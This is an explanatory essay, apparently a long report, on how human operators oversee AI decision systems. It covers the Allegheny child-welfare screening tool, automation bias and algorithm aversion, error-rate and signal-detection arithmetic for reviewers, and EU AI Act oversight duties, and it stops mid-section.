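# Human operators in AI systems: evaluating and shaping their conduct against ethical principles

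## The operator's part in a human-machine system

Organisations that use AI for decisions with serious consequences usually leave part of the decision to a person. For example, a radiologist checks the bleed that a tool has marked on a head scan, or a programmer approves the commands that a coding agent proposes to run. An operator is someone who uses, supervises or approves the output of an AI system as part of a job. Human oversight is an arrangement that lets a person monitor an AI system and correct, override or stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy AI have converged on oversight as a way to prevent harm, put ethical priorities into practice and comply with the law. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Its reliability depends heavily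 on what the operator does, and operators can go wrong in different ways.

### A risk score at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected abuse and neglect. For many of these reports, state law lets the county decide whether to investigate, and a call screener must choose to open an investigation ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out"). According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the screener has the caller's account and administrative records on the children and adults involved, including earlier contact with child welfare and criminal history. The records contain hundreds of data elements, so they are hard to use systematically in every case.

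In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives a more exact definition in a summary of research on such tools, where it says the model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The difference matters to anyone reading the score, because a child can suffer harm that never comes before a court.

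Some scores also set a default decision. If the score is between 18 and 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen-in. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software sets the decision to screen-out. Supervisors at the intake office may override either default. An override is an operator's decision not to follow the machine's recommendation.

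The agency should not investigate an allegation that would not count as abuse or neglect under state law, even if the score is high. A child with a long history in the system will probably get a high score whatever the caller has reported. The model forecasts a court order, while the screener judges an allegation, so a screener who departs from a high score has not necessarily contradicted the forecast. A high score also does not mean that removal is likely. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that, for a similar tool from the same team of developers, the probability of removal within two years is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at a score of 20, so even at the top of the scale removal is slightly less likely than not.

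The county wants to miss fewer children in danger and to spare families intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely. Both aims are ethical, but a screener can't tell from them what to do with a particular call. An operator norm provides that guidance by restating an ethical principle as something an operator must do or must not do. An example would be: "Do not screen in a family on the score alone if the allegation falls outside the legal definition."

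### Approving, monitoring, or setting the goals

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the three usual arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision. A person "on the loop" lets the system run, watches it and intervenes on exceptions. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

Having an operator approve each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest form of oversight, and operators start rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if operators accept an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person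 formally made it.

AI agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps on their own, strain this arrangement further. After approving enough of an agent's requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Users have to oversee the agent while also trying to get a job done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval of every action as impossible by construction for an agent on a long task. Many agents do pause for approval at selected points, but somebody has to choose those points, and the agent acts without approval between them.

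Monitoring doesn't slow the system down, but it depends on a person staying alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, and on a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Setting goals and reviewing results works at almost any volume, but the operator learns of harm to an individual late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) still predicts that delayed review will become more common because, unlike live supervision, it scales with autonomous systems.

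The image of a loop is hard to apply to real jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate, and so is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but not necessary to it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. By this test, a default in Allegheny's software leaves the operator a gate if somebody still has to confirm it and a switch if it takes effect unless somebody objects, though the screen could look the same in both cases.

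The answer can also differ between decisions made by the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses a route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. A person can influence the braking only in advance, by adjusting the thresholds that trigger it. Allegheny County's managers have the same kind of influence when they set the high-risk protocol to begin at 18.

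*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) draws the lines by risk instead, reserving monitoring for low-risk systems and recommending active involvement in decisions where the risk is medium or high. It also puts a "human in command" above both, with the final say over the system. The causal test is more useful for studying operators' conduct because it shows what a lapse would do. If a gatekeeper leaves the desk, the work stops and somebody soon notices, but if a monitor leaves, nothing visible changes. Nothing visible happens either when a monitor watches closely and rightly leaves the system alone, so nobody can tell from a log with no interventions whether the monitor was diligent or asleep.

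Large organisations often combine the arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist reviews the tool's marks on each patient's scan and can overrule them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy. The front-line radiologist, like the user of a coding agent, is both user and overseer. The three see different information and can make different mistakes.

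### Relying too much, too little, and well

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants and to discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a screener opens an investigation because the screen shows "high-risk protocol", even though the allegation plainly falls outside the legal definition. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a caller describes something alarming but the screener lets the report go because the screen shows "low-risk protocol".

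Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It overlaps with automation bias, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart, but complacency concerns how closely a person watches, whereas automation bias concerns how much weight the machine's output gets in the decision. A complacent screener stops opening the case records. A screener with automation bias may open them, read something that contradicts the score, and explain it away. (Why people do either is a question for psychology, and a large one.)

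The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which the operator rejects machine advice that they should have followed. Suppose the caller's account is mild, but the score is 19 because several databases together show a long and serious history. The screener dismisses the score because they believe a computer cannot know a family. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list this as one way oversight can do harm, since people who trust a system too little or are overconfident in themselves override accurate and fair outputs.

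Calibrated reliance lies between them. It means following the machine when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the most demanding standard for oversight, above taking over when the system fails and catching its errors, because the operator must also leave good outputs alone. The override rate is a poor measure of it. For example, two supervisors might each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, ten of them wrong, and each override ten. The first overrides the ten wrong ones and ends with 100 correct decisions. The second overrides ten that were right, accepts the ten wrong ones, and ends with 80. Risk scores are harder still to assess because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong, and the fact that a family never comes before a judge does not prove that its high score was mistaken.

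### Three ways of falling short

Reliance describes how an operator relates to the machine, but whether the operator lives up to an ethical principle is a broader question. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for good oversight: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. If the power is missing, for example because a stop button is not connected to anything, the fault lies with whoever designed the arrangement, not with the operator. The other conditions suggest three failures that are at least partly the operator's, though the failures do not correspond one to one with the conditions.

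**The operator may not notice the problem.** For example, the screener confirms a score without seeing that it rests on another family's records. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into steps that can each fail: the relevant information has to be available, and the operator has to detect it and then interpret it correctly. Attention can also lapse. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind drifts. The natural test is a planted test case, a case with a known right answer placed in an operator's normal work to see how he or she handles it. The clue must be visible in the material, or the test only measures the software. Possible remedies include clearer displays, more time, and AI literacy training, which teaches operators what a system can do, where it fails and how to check it. Another is cognitive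 forcing, a procedure that makes people think before accepting advice, for instance by recording their own answer first.

**Noticing a problem but deferring to the machine.** Here the screener sees that something is wrong but confirms the score anyway. According to the EDPS, operators may do this because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on complex data. The institution can add to the pressure. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited them from doing so.

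A planted error would not distinguish these advisers from people who had seen nothing wrong, since both groups let the error through. The tester also has to find out what the operator privately believed, for example by collecting a judgement before the machine's answer appears, or a confidential one afterwards, and comparing it with what the operator did. Training in spotting errors does not help an operator who noticed the error and still let it through. It is more promising to give operators real authority to override the machine, protect them from blame for reasonable overrides, and keep the paperwork for an override short.

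**Using the machine to do what one knows is wrong.** A screener who has already made up his mind about a family might enter details selectively until the score supports him. A manager might let a pay-setting system underpay staff because it saves the company money and "the system" can take the blame. Both have the knowledge and self-control to act well, but their intentions are wrong. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income to generate debt notices. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under policies and targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The example is weaker than the EDPS suggests, because an employee who never properly reviewed a notice did not know it was wrong, and one who knew but sent it out of fear of a supervisor was deferring to authority. Robodebt fits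 only to the extent that staff understood the harm and went along to meet their own targets.

Testing for misuse means giving people something to gain from a wrong result and comparing what they do with and without the machine. Planting an error tells the tester little, because an operator intent on misuse would notice the error and welcome it. The remedies are incentives, clear prohibitions, records that tie decisions to named people, and systems that refuse certain requests. An operator who defers to the machine needs more discretion, but giving a dishonest one more discretion would create more opportunity for misuse. An organisation that misdiagnoses the failure may therefore make it worse. Diagnosis is difficult because all three failures can leave the same work record, a wrong recommendation that a person approved.

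### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can explain why errors should occur, predict where, and, with some arithmetic, show how much a given lapse would matter, but it cannot show how often the lapse happens. Legal and conceptual analysis establishes what an operator ought to do, and without that standard nobody could say that an operator had failed to meet it.

Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes. A researcher who decides at random which participants see wrong advice can attribute the difference in their answers to the advice. These experiments are less realistic, however, because participants often face an unfamiliar task and their mistakes harm no one. Trials of training, warnings and procedures use the same logic to test whether a remedy works, though often only over the hours or days that the trial lasts. Workplace surveys reach people doing their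 own jobs, but they mostly collect what people say about their conduct, and a before-and-after survey without a comparison group cannot separate the effect of a course from the effects of everything else that happened in between.

Work records and accident investigations show how operators behave when the stakes are real, but the right answer is often unknown, and investigators look hardest at the cases that ended badly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a related problem in testing AI models, which is that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees. It reports that some researchers recommend field-testing in the operational environment as a complement. Planted test cases apply that idea to operators by placing cases with known answers in their ordinary work, provided that staff do not recognise the planted cases and nobody acts on them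 as though they were real. At a child-welfare hotline, the second condition means catching a fictitious report before an investigator visits a home.

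## Why people miss machine errors, and how to calculate the effect

Most explanations of why operators miss a machine's errors are older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to watch for faults. Engineers had automated the work partly because they thought people were unreliable, but they left people the tasks they could not automate, including the job of checking the automation.

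### Boredom, competing tasks, shortcuts and shared responsibility

Bainbridge argues that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

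Staying alert would not be enough either. A company installs a computer because the computer can take more into account and decide faster than a person. The operator therefore can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Allegheny's screeners can't recompute a risk score, but they can compare it with the caller's account.

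On this account, the worst jobs are those in which the operator suddenly has to act after a long quiet period. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who monitors an automated system and has to take over within seconds has no time to do this, and may also have lost the skill. People can also be expected to miss slow failures more often than abrupt ones, because automatic control compensates for a developing fault and hides it until it is too large to contain.

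*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed a single attention-based model of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. The review found that complacency occurs when an operator has several things to do and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Such an operator is busy rather than bored, and should catch more errors if somebody takes the other tasks away. This account fits a programmer supervising a coding agent, or a crowded intake office, better than the half-hour limit does. The two accounts can also lead to conflicting advice, because extra duties might keep a bored monitor awake but would also create the competition for attention that makes people complacent.

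A third explanation is that people take mental shortcuts. Weighing evidence is tiring and the machine is usually right, so people rely on its answer instead of looking for themselves. If so, they should make commission errors even when the contrary evidence is on the screen, and asking for their own answer first should help, because it removes the shortcut. Some direct evidence comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), in which participants put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The effect on the quality of the participants' own information was small, however, so lower effort does not always mean many more mistakes.

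The last explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when someone else shares the duty, whether a second reviewer or the machine itself. It implies that naming one accountable person should help, and that adding reviewers should help less than expected. For example, two independent reviewers who each catch 60 percent of errors would together catch 84 percent. If each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 40 percent, together they catch 64 percent, hardly more than one careful reviewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce missed targets by having two people search together, which did not increase detection. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since two people may also miss the same targets because those targets are hard to see.

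### Why a more reliable machine can have a less watchful operator

Under all four explanations, an operator can become less careful as the machine improves, and not necessarily out of laziness. Suppose that checking an output takes two minutes and catches 60 percent of errors. If the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the operator finds one error in every 33 checks, or about one an hour. If the machine is wrong in 1 percent, the operator finds one in every 167 checks, or about one every five and a half hours of checking. An operator with other work to do will learn from experience that checking rarely finds an error.

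Lecture slides from NASA describe a similar trade-off, in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The slides propose transparency as a remedy, to help people stay aware of the situation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

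An operator who approves everything leaves the machine's error rate unchanged. Inattention alone can therefore remove the benefit of review, but it cannot make the results worse than the machine's own. That happens only if the operator also overrides correct outputs. Inattention may still leave the organisation worse off if it would never have used the machine without a reviewer.

### When review makes the results worse

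Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, H the share of its wrong outputs that the operator corrects, and F the share of its right outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. The errors that remain are the AI's errors that the operator let through, e(1 − H), and the errors that the operator introduced, (1 − e)F. Adding them gives:

final error = e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F

Suppose an operator with H = 60 percent and F = 2 percent reviews 10,000 cases, and the AI is wrong in 5 percent of them, or 500. The operator corrects 300 of the wrong outputs, misses 200, and wrongly overrides 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs. That leaves 390 errors, so the review lowers the error rate from 5 percent to 3.9 percent.

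Now suppose a better AI is wrong in only 1 percent of cases. The same operator corrects 60 of the 100 wrong outputs, lets 40 through, and wrongly overrides 198 of the 9,900 right ones. That leaves 238 errors, or about 2.4 percent, more than twice as many as the AI would have made alone. The operator is no worse at the job, but now has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly override.

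Review reduces error only if e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F is smaller than e. Subtracting e(1 − H) from both sides leaves (1 − e)F < eH, which says that the operator must correct more outputs than he or she spoils. Solving for e gives the break-even condition:

e > F / (F + H)

This operator breaks even at an AI error rate of 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2 percent, and does net harm below that rate. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the operator would have to keep F below about 0.6 percent while still correcting 60 percent of the errors to be useful.

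The calculation assumes that every justified override yields the right answer. This is always true for a yes-or-no decision, because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong dose. If only half of the justified overrides yield the right answer, the error rate in the first example is 5.4 percent, and review does harm even with the weaker AI.

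The formula also counts every error as equally bad. With the better AI, the operator prevents 60 errors and creates 198, so review is still worthwhile if the average prevented error would have done more than 3.3 times as much damage as the average new one. Comparing the damage is partly an ethical judgement. In Allegheny, a mistaken override can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

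The fact-checking experiment is a real case of people falling below the break-even point. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and some also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Agarwal and colleagues found that when this estimate was close to 0 or 1, participants were right significantly less often than they would have been by following the AI. The cause was almost entirely overconfidence in their own information, as they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, so warning these participants against trusting the AI could have made them less accurate.

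The best design in the experiment let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the rest. The formula shows why this can work when the AI's error rate varies widely between cases. Suppose the AI's 5 percent error rate comes from errors in 1 percent of 9,000 easy cases and 41 percent of 1,000 hard ones. As before, 390 errors remain if our operator reviews every case, but 266 remain if the operator reviews only the hard ones. This improvement requires that the AI's confidence be a good guide to which cases are hard, and that the operator perform equally well when every case is hard.

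The gain may shrink as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, they estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design would still give people a substantial share of the cases, though a much smaller one, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Their participants needed no training, and a specialist with information the AI lacks could improve accuracy more. The researchers also acknowledge that society may want people to make the final decision even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

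### Telling errors apart and being ready to intervene

H and F usually rise and fall together, because an operator who becomes more suspicious corrects more wrong outputs and also spoils more right ones. Signal detection theory separates how well an operator can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how readily he or she intervenes.

The theory starts from the idea that each output gives the operator an impression, strong or weak, that something is wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give stronger impressions than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. The operator intervenes when the impression is stronger than some threshold. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the operator can tell the two apart. The name for that distance is d′ ("d-prime"):

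d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. For our operator, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is about 2.3. An operator who overrode outputs at random would have H equal to F, so d′ would be zero.

The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the operator's threshold for intervening. When c is zero, the operator misses wrong outputs and overrides right ones at the same rate. Our operator's criterion is 0.9, which means they are reluctant to intervene. In the table, d′ stays at 2.3 and only the threshold changes.

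| Right outputs wrongly overridden (F) | Wrong outputs corrected (H) | Final error if the AI is wrong in 5% | Final error if the AI is wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 60% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 75% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 85% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

With the weaker AI, the operators in the first two rows are almost equally accurate, although one corrects nearly three times as many errors as the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies which measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI don't show how a tool's design has moved the threshold. It contrasts tools that recommend an answer with "hypothesis-driven" tools, which leave people's threshold about where it is without AI.

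*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An operator could be good at detecting one and poor at detecting the other, so each needs its own H and F. Unfairness is often harder to see in a single case. Gaube and colleagues point out that checking whether a system treats groups fairly requires looking across many decisions. A screener who sees one family at a time may have a d′ close to zero for that kind of unfairness, and being more willing to intervene would not make up for it.

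Clearer displays, more time and AI literacy training should mainly raise d′. Suppose one of these raises our operator's d′ from 2.3 to 3 while H stays at 60 percent. F then falls from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, and the final error with the better AI is 0.7 percent, so review helps again. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the material both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

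Other remedies probably affect mainly the threshold for overriding. A general warning that AI makes mistakes, protection from blame for overriding, and a shorter override form all make people readier to intervene, but none of them helps people identify which outputs are wrong. A default decision, or a manager who questions every override, raises the threshold. Cognitive forcing could both help people identify errors and lower the threshold, since working out one's own answer produces new evidence and may also make disagreement easier. To separate these effects, a trial needs to count the correct outputs that people overrode as well as the errors they caught.

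### What happens when errors are rare

People who rarely find anything wrong become more likely to miss a problem when there is one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when one in two trials contained a target, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

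Professionals show the same tendency. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* compared how radiologists read breast scans in a clinic and in a laboratory test that contained many more cancers. The researchers had added extra cases to the clinic's normal work, but even with these, only about 1 percent of cases there had cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, and none of those in the clinic reported recognising an added case.

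Part of the cause is a shift in the criterion, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. But people also stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses to searchers who decide that nothing is there before they have inspected the target. An operator who stops early has less evidence, which should lower d′ too. Making operators more willing to report errors would not help them catch errors they never looked at.

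Adding people does not reliably prevent misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1 percent of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because when the average person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Voting reduced misses when cancerous cells were more common.

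The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, often to provide training data for AI. Labellers received feedback on one stream of images, which had known answers, while a second stream supplied the labels the researchers wanted. Cancerous cells always made up 20 percent of the second stream. Raising their share of the feedback images from 20 to 50 percent reduced misses in the second stream, but also shifted the balance between misses and false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar laboratory result. Of seven manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, and these also raised false alarms. Both results look more like a greater willingness to report a target than a better ability to recognise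 one.

Inserting known cases into the work itself does not always help either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Bainbridge worried that operators would stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raised its failure rate. Practice cases that operators can tell apart from live work should carry less of that risk.

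In most of these experiments, people searched for targets without seeing a machine's answer, so the numbers do not carry over directly to people checking an AI, though the direction of the effect probably does. Some of the shift is also reasonable. For our operator, with a d′ of 2.3 and an AI that is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the threshold that minimises total error leads the operator to correct only 20 percent of wrong outputs and override fewer than 0.1 percent of right ones. This gives an error rate of just under 0.9 percent, slightly better than the AI alone. If letting an AI error through is 20 times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the best threshold is far lower, and the operator should correct 68 percent of wrong outputs and accept overriding 3.2 percent of right ones. An employer who wants operators to intervene readily against rare errors therefore has to tell them how bad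 those errors are, because operators will learn only the frequency of errors from experience.

### Giving people error rates, like components

Engineers developed human reliability analysis largely for nuclear power plants. It estimates the probability that a person will make an error, much as engineers estimate the probability that a pump or valve will fail. The analyst breaks a job into steps and gives each step a baseline probability of error, taken from tables, simulator data or expert judgement. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, time pressure and display quality, and combines the results with the failure probabilities of the equipment.

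The simplest way to estimate how many errors go uncaught is to multiply the AI's error rate by the reviewer's miss rate. If an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and a reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, 0.5 percent of cases end in an uncaught error. This is correct only if the reviewer's miss rate is still 10 percent on the cases the AI gets wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A blurred scan is hard for both the AI and the reviewer. Both may rely on the same faulty record. The reviewer has also usually seen the AI's answer, which may have influenced their judgment.

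The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method from the nuclear industry, represents such dependence with five levels between one human task and the next. At the "high" level, a baseline error probability N becomes (1 + N)/2 if the previous task has failed. For our reviewer, this raises the chance of missing an AI error from 10 percent to 55 percent, and the share of uncaught errors from 0.5 percent to 2.75 percent. The result therefore changes more than fivefold depending on a level that the analyst has to choose by judgement, from a scale made for human tasks that follow other human tasks. There is little guidance for AI. The University of York's *Human/machine interactions*, part of its guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems, asks developers to identify how interactions between people and the system could lead to dangerous deviations, but its entry under practical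 guidance reads "To be determined".

The joint-error formula avoids part of this problem, because H is the share of the AI's errors that the operator corrects. But H depends on the AI as much as on the operator. Suppose half of an AI's errors are obvious, and the operator corrects 90 percent of those, while the other half are subtle, and the operator corrects 30 percent. H is 60 percent overall. If the developer fixes all the obvious errors, the AI's error rate drops from 5 to 2.5 percent and H drops to 30 percent, although the operator has not changed. The final error rate falls only from 3.9 to 3.7 percent, and the AI would now do better alone. Measurements of H therefore go out of date when the model changes, and an operator's score on easy errors is a poor guide to their score on hard ones.

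*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, because few of the usual solutions, such as procedures and automation, would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. Bainbridge had already noted that procedures cannot cover every possibility, and that it is therefore odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The objection is strong against a table that lists only the ways people go wrong, but weaker against measuring H and F together, since an operator's useful departures from routine count towards H. Still, neither number would reflect a radiologist noticing that every scan from one machine carries the wrong patient's name.

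## Turning ethical principles into behaviour that can be checked

To count an operator's corrections and mistaken overrides, someone must first decide what the operator should have done in each case. Principles such as fairness and care are too general to settle that, so an employer has to turn them into specific duties, and the law is the obvious place to start.

### What the rules require, and of whom

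The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes understanding the system's limits, noticing anomalies, overriding an output and stopping the system. The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

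Neither article specifies what the person at the screen should do. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act uses "operator" to mean providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, not the person at the screen. A radiologist on a hospital's staff therefore has no duty of her own under either article, although one who works for herself may count as a deployer. The hospital must give its staff radiologist the authority to overrule a tool's mark, but the hospital and her profession have to work out when she should use it.

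Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, before these duties took effect. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system already on the market by its starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. The Commission can now also limit Article 14 for some products if their own safety law gives at least equal protection. Article 26 is not among the articles it may limit, so deployers would still have to choose competent overseers.

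The amendments also softened the duty on AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the old Article 4 as an obligation to ensure that staff were AI-literate. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes the new duty as closer to an obligation of means than one of result. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old article already contained the words "to their best extent". Still, an employer can now answer an inspector by showing that it ran a course, whether or not anybody learned from it. That should not be enough for people who oversee high-risk systems. Mondaq notes that deployers must still ensure these people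 are competent, and attendance is weak evidence of competence.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can be automated in this sense if it rests decisively on a score, even if an employee has the power to decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act and still be making automated decisions. Guidance from the Dutch data protection regulator comes closer to a rule for how operators should act. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the person must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. At a child-welfare hotline, that would include what the caller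 said.

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, is not binding. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. Negotiators under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been drafting rules for autonomous weapons. Their 2025 drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and for limits on a weapon's targets and on where and for how long it operates. These limits are much easier to check than the judgement, because an inspector can read a time limit in an order but would need to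 know a great deal about a strike to say whether the judgement behind it suited the context.

### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, and its drafting history does not explain why. Because the Act omits algorithm aversion, a provider that wants to be safe may design its system to encourage doubt about every output, leaving the deployer and the people whose cases it decides to bear the consequences of mistaken overrides. Such a design mainly lowers the threshold for intervening, as does a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may accept these mistakes because a mistaken override at least leaves the decision with a person.

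Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act puts the explicit duty on the provider, which has less control over automation bias than the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training, tiredness, the social environment, and whether operators have to answer for the results. The deployer controls most of these. If a benefits office gives each caseworker 200 files a day, for example, nobody has time to act on the provider's warnings, even if a clear one appears on every screen. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should include help against automation bias, so that deployers share the duty. They call this reading plausible, and no court has settled it.

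Enforcement would be difficult in either case, because awareness is a state of mind. Courts could infer it from evidence, as criminal courts do with intent, but one bad decision rarely shows that the operator was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review working conditions, including what operators were told and how quickly they decided. Time stamps can show that an operator did not read a 40-page file if they spent only six seconds on it, but even 20 minutes would not prove that they read it.

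Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider does not fulfil its duty merely by displaying a warning, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They would read it as requiring measures that make biased decisions less likely. This reading is better for testing compliance, because an employer cannot measure awareness directly but can measure how many wrong outputs operators correct and how many right ones they spoil. A warning that changes neither number has not helped the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

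### Checking that the operator could have acted well

A poor result may not be the operator's fault. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about oversight:

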